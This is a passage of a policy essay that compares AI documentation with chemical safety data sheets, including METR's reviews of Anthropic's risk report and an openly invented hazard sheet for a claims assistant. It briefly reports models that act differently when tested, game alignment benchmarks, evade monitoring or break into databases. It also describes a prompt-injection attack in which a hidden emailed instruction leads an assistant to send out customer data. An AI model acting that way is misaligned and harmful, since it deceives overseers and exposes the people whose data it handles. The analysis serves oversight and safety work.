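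Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked part of Anthropic's August report for METR that October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

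Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they gave a different main reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Capabilities are growing, so if limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the next model could make the rating obsolete even with the same safeguards.

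The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the whole public report carefully could therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

The American chemical rule, by contrast, doesn't let suppliers withhold an ingredient's hazards as trade secrets. Evidence that monitoring misses certain behaviour is more like a glove's breakthrough time, which is how long a chemical takes to get through the glove, than like a secret formula. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since publishing them could show people or models how to avoid detection. Chemical suppliers rarely have that problem, because publishing a glove's breakthrough time doesn't change how fast a solvent gets through it.

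In November METR published two further assessments based on much wider access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

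In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which SiliconANGLE describes as a doubling of the pace of AI progress from before AI sped it up. Anthropic had reported that they had not crossed it, though with less confidence than before. The outside review therefore revealed a specific disagreement that Anthropic's own report could not have. Because most of the best evidence is secret, readers can't judge who is right.

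METR's position is much weaker than that of a chemical inspector. European inspectors can demand a data sheet by law and fine the supplier, whereas METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it and could publish on agreed terms. The inspectors also have published criteria to compare the sheet with. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can clearly verify or falsify. She adds that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. An outside reviewer can therefore judge whether a company's argument is convincing, but has no standard measure like the LD50 to check it against.

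### Whether readers understand the documents

Research on the readers of AI documents has mostly studied the people who build and document AI. Arnold and colleagues list earlier studies, mostly based on surveys and interviews, of whether organisations adopt the formats, whether people find them useful and trustworthy, and whether developers fill them in completely. They list no studies of whether readers understand the documents.

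One study came closer to ordinary users. Anamaria Crisan and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people while they worked with standard and interactive model cards. Some specialized in machine learning or AI ethics, and others were analysts who used machine learning models in their jobs without being experts. The participants thought aloud, which can show where readers get stuck but doesn't measure how much they understand.

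Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 master's students in law, data protection and AI about AI Cards. About 30% held notable positions in public bodies, companies or charities. The students attended a session on the AI Act and the cards before answering, so they were much better prepared than an employee who comes across a card at work.

The students rated ten statements about usability from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The standard method converts these ratings into a score out of 100, and the cards got 66.3. (The published averages for the ten statements give a score of about 67; unanswered questions may explain the difference.) Products that researchers have tested with this scale typically score around 68, so the cards were about average.

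| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The cards are easy to use | 3.96 |
| Most people would learn to use them very quickly | 3.91 |
| I feel very confident using them | 3.43 |
| Users would need a technical person's support | 3.35 |
| I would need to learn a lot before using them | 3.30 |

On average, the students found the cards easy but leaned towards thinking that users would need technical help. If postgraduates who have just had an introduction expect this, a shop assistant or machine operator would probably need more help. However, the statements applied to the whole framework, and its machine-readable part may account for some of the difficulty.

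All 23 students thought the cards were at least somewhat useful for communicating among developers and with authorities, but four thought they had no value for communicating with the public. The students' suggestions included adding a key to the abbreviations, details of tests and known bugs, and the system's limitations. A few readers were enough to notice that the limitations were missing, which is a serious omission from a summary of risks.

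The chemical studies give good reason to distrust these opinions about the card. The petrochemical workers in Conklin's study were satisfied with their data sheets but understood less than half of the health information. The students might likewise have rated Proctify's card as clear without being able to say when an instructor should ignore an alarm.

A SiliconANGLE article on the August risk report shows that an experienced reader can misunderstand a long document. The article described the report's first threat model as covering catastrophic harms such as help with biological weapons, and the second as covering smaller hazards, including models that tamper with an organisation's systems. But Anthropic's heading for the first threat model is misalignment in high-stakes settings, which is where such tampering belongs. A reader of the article could therefore conclude that Anthropic had raised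 its rating for a minor hazard, when the rating was for one of the catastrophic risks. This is a single article, probably written within hours of the report's release, and it does not show how often readers make such mistakes.

None of these studies gave employees a document about an AI system they use at work and tested their understanding of it, as Kolp, Phillips and Conklin did with data sheets. The studies therefore provide no figure to compare with the two-thirds found for chemical workers. They also provide no evidence on whether people who read a model card, an AI Card or a workplace notice then use the system more safely.

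## Whether AI hazards can be classified as chemical hazards are

The fixed phrases on a chemical safety data sheet come from classification, so an AI hazard sheet could use such phrases only if AI systems could be classified in a similar way. Chemical classification requires a property of the product itself, a test that gives the same result in different laboratories, a published cut-off and a rule for mixtures. Some chemical hazards meet these requirements much better than others.

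### Flash point and cancer

A liquid's flash point is the lowest temperature at which its vapour catches fire from a small flame under standard conditions. A technician warms a sample in a closed cup, applies the flame at intervals and notes the temperature at which the vapour flashes. The GHS categorises the liquid by its flash point and boiling point.

| Category | Flash point | Signal word | Hazard statement | Example |
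|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 23 °C; boils at 35 °C or lower | Danger | Extremely flammable liquid and vapour | Diethyl ether |
| 2 | Below 23 °C; boils above 35 °C | Danger | Highly flammable liquid and vapour | Acetone |
| 3 | 23 to 60 °C | Warning | Flammable liquid and vapour | White spirit |
| 4 | Above 60 °C, up to 93 °C | Warning | Combustible liquid | Aniline |

The 23 °C cut-off has a practical meaning because a liquid with a flash point below it can ignite in an ordinary workroom. Mixtures add little difficulty, since the supplier can test the mixture itself. For some mixtures, the supplier may instead calculate the flash point and skip the test if the result is at least 5 °C above the relevant cut-off.

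Cancer hazards are much harder to classify. The GHS puts known human carcinogens in Category 1A, presumed ones (mostly on evidence from animals) in Category 1B and suspected ones in Category 2. These categories rank the strength of the evidence, not potency, so a weak carcinogen with good human data ranks above a strong one with evidence from only a few animal studies. Experts can disagree because they have to weigh how many species developed tumours, in which organs, and whether the same mechanism would work in people. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency called the weedkiller glyphosate "probably carcinogenic to humans", while ECHA's experts concluded in 2017, and again in 2022, that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen.

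Cut-offs are also partly conventions. Before harmonisation, countries defined carcinogens differently, according to the United Nations text. So needing expert judgement and somewhat arbitrary cut-offs would not rule out classifying AI hazards. But the experts who disagreed about glyphosate were all studying the same molecule, while experts assessing an AI hazard may not be studying the same thing.

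### Why AI systems fit the scheme badly

A file of model weights is as fixed as a molecule, but an AI system's hazards are easier to change than those of a substance such as water. Changing the instructions, tools or safeguards around the model can change what the system does, and so can further training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than twenty cents, after which the model complied with nearly any harmful request.

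Many AI harms also depend on the user. An administrator can use a list of weaknesses in a company's network to repair them, and a thief can use it to break in, whereas drain cleaner burns anyone whose skin it touches. One way around this is to classify the capability and leave its use to the risk assessment. "Can find exploitable flaws in unfamiliar software" is true of a system whoever operates it, just as "Toxic if swallowed" is true of a liquid whether or not anyone intends to drink it. This works less well for offensive remarks or bad advice, where the harm depends on who the reader is and what the reader does next.

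Testers can deal with random variation in an AI system's answers by asking the same thing a hundred times and reporting a rate. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have brought out an ability that the testers missed. A test can therefore show that a system is able to do something but can seldom show that it isn't. Unlike chemicals, models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, as Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report.

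AI tests also become less useful as models improve, whereas the closed-cup flash-point test will continue to distinguish acetone from white spirit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

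Benchmarks can be enough to sort AI systems into hazard categories, because they usually put systems in roughly the right order, even though they don't show how much more dangerous one is than another. But each cut-off between categories has to correspond to something that happens in the world, and for some hazards it would have to move. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts security flaws, which are present in software from the start, with safety hazards, which fall on a spectrum that shifts as expectations change. The same output may offend one group and not another, or become offensive years after release.

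The comparison is weakest for mixtures. The GHS formula for acute toxicity works because the ingredients' effects roughly add up. An AI assistant might be able to read incoming email, search a customer database and send messages. None of these functions is dangerous alone, but a stranger could email the assistant a hidden instruction to look up customers' details and send them out. Adding up the hazards of the separate functions would not predict this attack, which is called prompt injection. Chemicals can also create new hazards when they react, as they did at the Alabama paper mill, and the data sheet covers reactions separately. In AI systems such interactions are normal, so the only dependable rule is to test the whole system, and to test it again after a change.

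### Compute thresholds

Legislators have so far relied mostly on the number of computing operations used in training, which is easy to count. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

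A compute threshold is attractive because it is easy to administer. When California's technology department reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Compute does well on the first two criteria and tolerably on the third. But it is an input to the model, like the electricity a chemical plant uses, and not a property of the model. A model that exceeds the threshold gets no hazard class, and its users learn nothing about what it might do to them.

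The computation needed to reach a given capability also keeps falling as software improves, an effect that the research group Epoch AI measures. In December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that this figure includes training after pretraining, and a commenter there added that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

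If the figure is right, some of the most capable models of 2026 are not "frontier models" in California. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because the definition on the California Department of Technology's page covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, one model of that size. But developers must publish a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so a model below the threshold would apparently not need one.

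A lower compute threshold would cover more companies. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 operations because of the cost to smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He said the leading models use roughly 10^27, about 100 times as much. McCandlish's disclosure weakens that comparison, since a model trained with less than 10^26 operations used less than ten times the threshold. Smaller developers might still have to pay for compliance.

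A legal definition can also miss an event that people later care about. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought this a mistake. The American chemical rule has a residual category, "hazard not otherwise classified", for hazards that its other categories miss. California may revise its approach soon, as its governor announced next steps towards mandatory standards in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

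### Capability levels

Developers' safety frameworks are closer to chemical classification in that they divide hazards into classes and set levels within each class. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The levels described what a model could do, and the framework treated the safeguards it then needed as a separate question, just as chemical safety distinguishes hazard from risk.

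However, the cut-offs are defined in words rather than numbers. For biology, a model was rated High if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic technical training in creating a known threat. Evaluators have to decide what counts as meaningful and who counts as a novice, and two careful teams could decide differently. METR and Anthropic differed over a similar cut-off, Anthropic's early warning threshold for faster AI research.

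Assigning a capability level involves about as much judgement as assigning a cancer category, but the company that sells the model usually writes the criteria, runs the tests, holds most of the evidence and can revise the criteria later. By contrast, many agencies and academic toxicologists can read the studies on glyphosate.

Some companies have dealt sensibly with missing evidence. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the corresponding level of danger for chemical and biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out. The GHS formula similarly places mixtures with many unstudied ingredients in a more severe category.

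### Benchmark grades

The scheme that looks most like a chemical label is AILuminate, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers twelve hazards:

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy violations and breaches of intellectual property.
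- Contextual: sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice.

Testers send the system 12,000 prompts that its developer has not seen, and use other language models to judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. The share of responses that break them determines the grade.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
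| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

AILuminate therefore has classes, a published test and numerical cut-offs, and it avoids the mixture problem by testing the complete system. But four of its five grades depend on a reference system that MLCommons built from small, openly available models, whereas acetone's flammability class doesn't depend on how flammable other solvents are. If the reference violates the rules on 1% of prompts and a product on 0.4%, the product is graded "very good". If a later version of the benchmark used a better reference, with a rate of 0.5%, the same unchanged product would be graded only "good".

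Readers may also take the top grade to mean more than it does. A service that received a million such prompts a day could give up to a thousand violating answers and still be graded "excellent". The prompts are single requests, so the grade doesn't cover what a determined user could extract over a long conversation, or what an agent might do with access to a company's files. A good grade also doesn't mean that answers are correct, since an assistant that invents a tax rule might not violate anything.

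These grades measure how well a system declines or handles hazardous requests, which depends partly on its safeguards. If someone removes the safeguards, the grade is no longer valid. Capability levels don't have this weakness, but they give an employer much less information about ordinary use.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 two leading AI companies argued publicly over whether limits on AI could be based on a single number instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the idea on 22 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took it up on 30 November in an essay that called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

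The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text the model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens of

−ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

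*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a good predictor on a vast amount of data, so progress in prediction is what to track. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

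OpenAI also released data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The strongest point in the proposal's favour is that measuring compute alone would not necessarily have revealed this change, because better training methods can lower the loss without more computation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI had admitted the test text was small.

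Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, mainly because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning after pretraining. His best evidence uses OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability score in those figures comes from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index.

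| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, so a high loss can't show that a model is weak. This makes loss a poor basis for classification, because a regulator needs to be able to trust the models that pass.

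Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game a limit on loss. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). It could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. The limit might therefore steer companies towards a riskier way of reaching the same capability.

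The choice of units can also cause errors. Davidmanheim (2026) observed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. The model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69 and appears to have entered Pachocki's range of transformative capabilities. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

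Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, though Pachocki didn't quite propose that. They also apply more strongly to some periods than others. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from training after pretraining. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since early 2026, so perplexity may now capture more of the progress than it did then. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies. This covers more than perplexity does, but each part has the testing difficulties that perplexity avoids.

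A more basic problem for hazard classification is that nobody knows which capabilities a given loss value implies. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what the new capabilities would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A warehouse manager can use a flash point of 10 °C to predict what will happen and roughly when. Nobody could write a hazard statement from a loss of 0.69, although it might justify a pause in training.

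### Whether a coarse grade would help

The best case for classifying AI systems anyway is that regulators classified chemicals before they had perfect categories. Transport regulators had largely agreed on classes for physical hazards and acute toxicity well before the GHS, and hazards that were harder to classify were added later. When nobody could grade how dangerous carcinogens were, a workable scheme was to grade the evidence that they cause cancer. Employers could likewise use coarse AI categories to decide which systems need trained supervision. Critics would also have a definite claim to disprove, which Cotra found missing from companies' present statements about risk.

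However, a wrong grade may be worse than none because it makes people less careful. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, describes the general dilemma that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave serious risks unaddressed.

Which consideration matters more depends on what employers would do without grades. In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 20 have a serious fault. A test catches 14 of these and passes the other six, along with all the sound systems. In this example, human checking prevents 90% of the harm from a faulty system, and employers check only systems that fail the test.

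| Before grading | Harm without grades | Harm with grades |
|---|---|---|
| Employers checked every system | 2 | 7.4 |
| Employers checked none | 20 | 7.4 |

Harm is measured relative to the harm from one unchecked faulty system. The same imperfect test makes harm almost four times worse among careful employers and cuts it by 63% among careless ones. Most workplaces are probably somewhere in between. The danger comes almost entirely from marking systems as having passed, so a scheme that only gave warnings would do much less harm. Chemical classification only gives warnings. A liquid that falls outside every category gets no hazard statement, and suppliers may not print "Excellent" in its place.

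### The hazards that come closest

Errors in a narrow, fixed task are the best candidates for classification. An employer or an independent laboratory can run a payroll tool on 10,000 records with known answers and count its mistakes, including any difference in the error rate between groups of employees. Others can repeat the test, and the cut-off can be based on how serious a mistake is. Grill and colleagues' 90% standard for extracting data from chemical sheets was such a cut-off. The result applies only to one version of one system doing one job, so it is more like the flash point of a particular batch than that of a substance.

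Hacking ability comes next. A computer can check whether an attack worked, so the grader needs little judgement, and the system has the ability no matter who uses it. The hazard is also well established. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The tests would have to be replaced regularly as models master them, and a model's failure to break in would be only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

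The risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon is more like the risk that a chemical causes cancer, because evaluators have to infer it from partial evidence. They can score a model's knowledge of virology, but whether the model would enable a novice to make a weapon depends on practical skills that a quiz doesn't measure, and running the full experiment would be unethical. Grading the strength of the evidence would therefore be more honest than grading the danger.

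Misalignment is the furthest from meeting the requirements for classification. Testing a model may change its behaviour, there is no agreed measure on which to set a cut-off, and the same model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. Harms that arise in the user, such as relying too much on a tool or losing a skill through disuse, are real hazards of the work. They are hard to classify because researchers would have to measure them in people over months, and the results would vary with the job and the training as much as with the product.

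## A draft AI hazard sheet: what to copy, change and leave out

An AI hazard may need a warning even if nobody can grade it. Chemical suppliers write much of a data sheet in their own words, and AI providers could do the same under fixed headings. People have proposed parts of such a scheme since at least 2020.

### Earlier proposals

In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, Dodds (2020) applied the European principle of "no data, no market" to AI as a thought experiment. A company selling facial recognition, for example, would have to register the system, test it under agreed protocols and document its safety. Companies would share data and costs. But Dodds noted that it might be better to ban some uses outright, and that models can become less useful over time, so somebody has to keep paying for them.

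Natalie Zelenka and Nina Di Cara started the Data Hazards project in 2021. They wanted labels as visual as chemical hazard symbols, according to the project's *About* page. The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers, describes eleven labels in version 1.0, each with a picture, a description, examples and precautions. The founders say that the labels are not a checkbox exercise and that a group using them needn't reach a consensus. This suits a workshop, but a buyer couldn't use such labels to compare two products, because two suppliers could legitimately label the same fault differently.

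Others have made the comparison only briefly. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a model card as similar in principle to a material safety data sheet or a nutrition label. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, Chris Roberts compared AI with hazardous chemicals at work and suggested that workers should have a right to be informed about a disruptive new system, ask questions and be consulted.

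Singapore has come closest to putting a standard sheet into use. In July 2026 it launched voluntary guidelines for a "chatbot info card", which the minister responsible, Josephine Teo, likened to a medicine label, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026). Under the *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, the card covers what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. Each part needs at least one concrete statement, so a general assurance such as "we take safety seriously" isn't enough. The guidelines exclude tools that a company provides only to its own staff. In May, Teo had said the government would see how effective the labels were before deciding on the next step, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in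 talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026).

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a user study of AI labels modelled on the EU's energy labels, cites several papers that question whether AI trust seals and the older labelling schemes behind them work. The study itself favours labels but recommends that future work focus on interactive reports for particular users.

### From sixteen sections to nine

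The right-hand column below is a short hazard sheet for ClaimDraft, an AI assistant that an insurer's staff use. The assistant, its maker Harbour Software, and all the details and figures in the sheet are invented. ClaimDraft reads a claimant's form, letters and photographs and drafts a decision to pay the claim, pay part of it or refuse it. It runs on another company's general-purpose model. A claims handler checks each draft and sends the decision letter.

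| Chemical section | On an AI sheet | Entry for ClaimDraft (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Keep; add the version | ClaimDraft 3.2, Harbour Software; for home claims up to £5,000; urgent faults: extension 400 |
| 2. Hazards | Keep | May reach a wrong decision about a person; less accurate for some groups; may quote rules that do not exist; may obey instructions hidden in files |
| 3. Composition | New content: model, instructions, tools and data | General-purpose model, version of 14 October 2026; policy library; claims database (read only); cannot send letters |
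| 4. First aid | Keep, as first response | Stop, call claims support, correct any letter already sent |
| 5. Fire-fighting | Drop | – |
| 6. Spills | Merge with section 4 | – |
| 7. Handling and storage | Keep | Check every quoted rule against the policy; do not paste in medical records |
| 8. Exposure controls | Keep | Harbour: show the policy beside the draft. Insurer: allow at least ten minutes per draft |
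| 9. Physical properties | Drop | – |
| 10. Stability and reactivity | New content: what changes its behaviour | Retest after a change of model, instructions or tools; unreliable on files over 60 pages |
| 11. Toxicology | New content: test evidence | See the specialist section below |
| 12. Ecology | Drop; move harm to outsiders to section 2 | – |
| 13. Disposal | Drop; move data deletion to section 7 | – |
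| 14. Transport | Drop | – |
| 15. Regulation | Drop | – |
| 16. Other information | Keep | Revised 2 November 2026; now reads photographs |

A chemical safety data sheet describes harm to the environment in section 12, after the sections for workers and emergency crews. An AI hazard sheet for a claims office should describe harm to people outside the office near the top, because they face the most serious harm. For example, a family with a flooded kitchen may not get paid.

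The staff also face hazards. *You vs. the Robot Factory* (Sadowski, 2025) applies industrial hygiene methods to AI. Software can change the risk from a forklift or ventilation system it controls, though it has no physical substance and so can't burn or crush anyone by itself. It can also cause stress directly, for instance by setting the pace of work or taking over the skilled parts of a job.

Sadowski separates precautions that employers can take by reorganising work from precautions that developers must build into the software. Section 8 of the ClaimDraft sheet also separates them, because Harbour can display the policy beside the draft but only the insurer can give staff time to read it. Sadowski also recommends asking whether the AI is necessary. For example, a door with a switch may protect people from a machine better than a camera that has to recognise them.

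### The page for claims handlers

This is the version that a claims handler would receive. Its names and figures are invented too.

| ClaimDraft 3.2 | Page for claims handlers |
|---|---|
| Use it for | Drafting decisions on home claims up to £5,000. You must check every draft. |
| Do not use it for | Injuries, suspected fraud, or complaints about an earlier decision. |
| What can go wrong | It gets about 4 decisions in 100 wrong. Most of these mistakes refuse or cut a valid claim. When the claimant writes in a second language, it gets about 9 in 100 wrong. It may quote a rule that is not in the policy. It may obey instructions hidden in a claimant's files. |
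| Before you send a letter | Read what the claimant wrote before you read the draft. Find each quoted rule in the policy. Take at least ten minutes. |
| Stop if | You can't find a quoted rule, the draft mentions another customer, or it tells you to skip a check. Do not send it. Call extension 400. |
| If a wrong letter has gone out | Tell your team leader the same day. They will write to the claimant and correct the payment. |
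| Your rights | You can reject any draft. You can ask for the full sheet. |
| What has changed | Since 2 November 2026 it also reads photographs. Check them yourself. |

### The specialist section on test evidence

The insurer's safety and compliance staff would get all nine sections. Section 11 might read as follows, again with invented figures.

*Configuration: ClaimDraft 3.2 with the base model of 14 October 2026, Harbour's standard instructions and photograph reading switched on. Test set: 2,000 closed home claims under £5,000. Two senior handlers confirmed the correct decision in each. Review test: 40 handlers, randomly assigned to ten or four minutes per draft; each group saw 100 planted errors.*

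| Measure | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision, all claims | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 3.1–4.9% |
| Wrong decision, claimant writing in first language | 62 of 1,800 (3.4%) | 2.6–4.3% |
| Wrong decision, claimant writing in second language | 18 of 200 (9.0%) | 5.0–13.0% |
| Valid claim refused or reduced | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 1.8–3.2% |
| Citation of a non-existent clause | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) | 0.7–1.7% |
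| Susceptibility to indirect prompt injection via attachments | 21 of 300 (7.0%) | 4.1–9.9% |
| Planted errors detected, ten minutes per draft | 70 of 100 | 61–79% |
| Planted errors detected, four minutes per draft | 40 of 100 | 30–50% |

*Not tested: claims in other languages, files over 60 pages, repeated attempts by one claimant. The ranges for planted errors treat each error as independent, although each handler saw five, so the true uncertainty is larger. Harbour has not repeated these tests on any later configuration.*

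A specialist can see that the figure for second-language claimants rests on only 200 claims and could plausibly be as low as 5%. The handler doesn't need that detail, because the advice would be the same at 5% or 13%. The wording also differs in reading level. "It may obey instructions hidden in a claimant's files" scores grade 6.3 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, while the row on prompt injection, which describes the same hazard, scores 19.2. IMDA recommends roughly a secondary-school level for its cards and suggests checking with that formula.

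The specialist can also work out the reason for the ten-minute rule. In 1,000 claims, ClaimDraft would get about 40 decisions wrong. If handlers catch real errors as often as planted ones, 12 wrong letters go out at ten minutes per draft and 24 at four minutes. The shorter review doubles the risk, although the hazard is the same. The extra six minutes per draft add up to 100 hours of work to stop 12 wrong letters, or more than eight hours each. An insurer might decide that this is too expensive, but it would know how many more wrong letters to expect.

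### Why there should be two documents

OSHA chose a single chemical sheet for every reader and relied on labels and training to make up for its weaknesses. The single sheet is the feature that designers of an AI scheme should be least willing to copy. The documents AI developers publish have the same fault. Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, quote Meta's description of Llama 3.1 as "an auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture", and consider such cards largely inscrutable to laypeople. In *AI System Disclosures*, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, expects the content and form of a disclosure to depend on its audience.

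*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card with a longer report on the same subjects. The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public. Each participant used the card for one of two hypothetical systems, a face-recognition checkout and a licence-plate reader, and the report for the other. They wrote an email for or against each system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

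| Participants | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The public's scores rose by about 0.9 standard deviations, a difference large enough for Phillips's experiment on chemical sheets to have detected. The experts' scores rose at least as much, so short versions can help experts too. However, the researchers were testing their own card. They also gave higher scores to emails that covered risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card covers all of these in labelled sections, so some of the gain may have come from following its layout. The emails also don't show whether people would operate the system safely.

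Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, which is a good reason to keep the long version too. OSHA objected that a second chemical sheet would double the paperwork. The extra paperwork is less of a problem for AI if providers keep the facts as structured data, as Golpayegani and colleagues propose, and produce both versions from that data, although someone still has to write the short version well.

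### Fixed headings and standard phrases

Fixed headings are worth copying because they are easy to add and gave the Canadian sheets good signposting. Experiments have not shown that they improve understanding, however. AI products may also change too quickly for any fixed form. For example, a form designed for chatbots that only wrote text would have had no place to describe an assistant's tools. A regulator could keep the nine headings and revise the required content more often.

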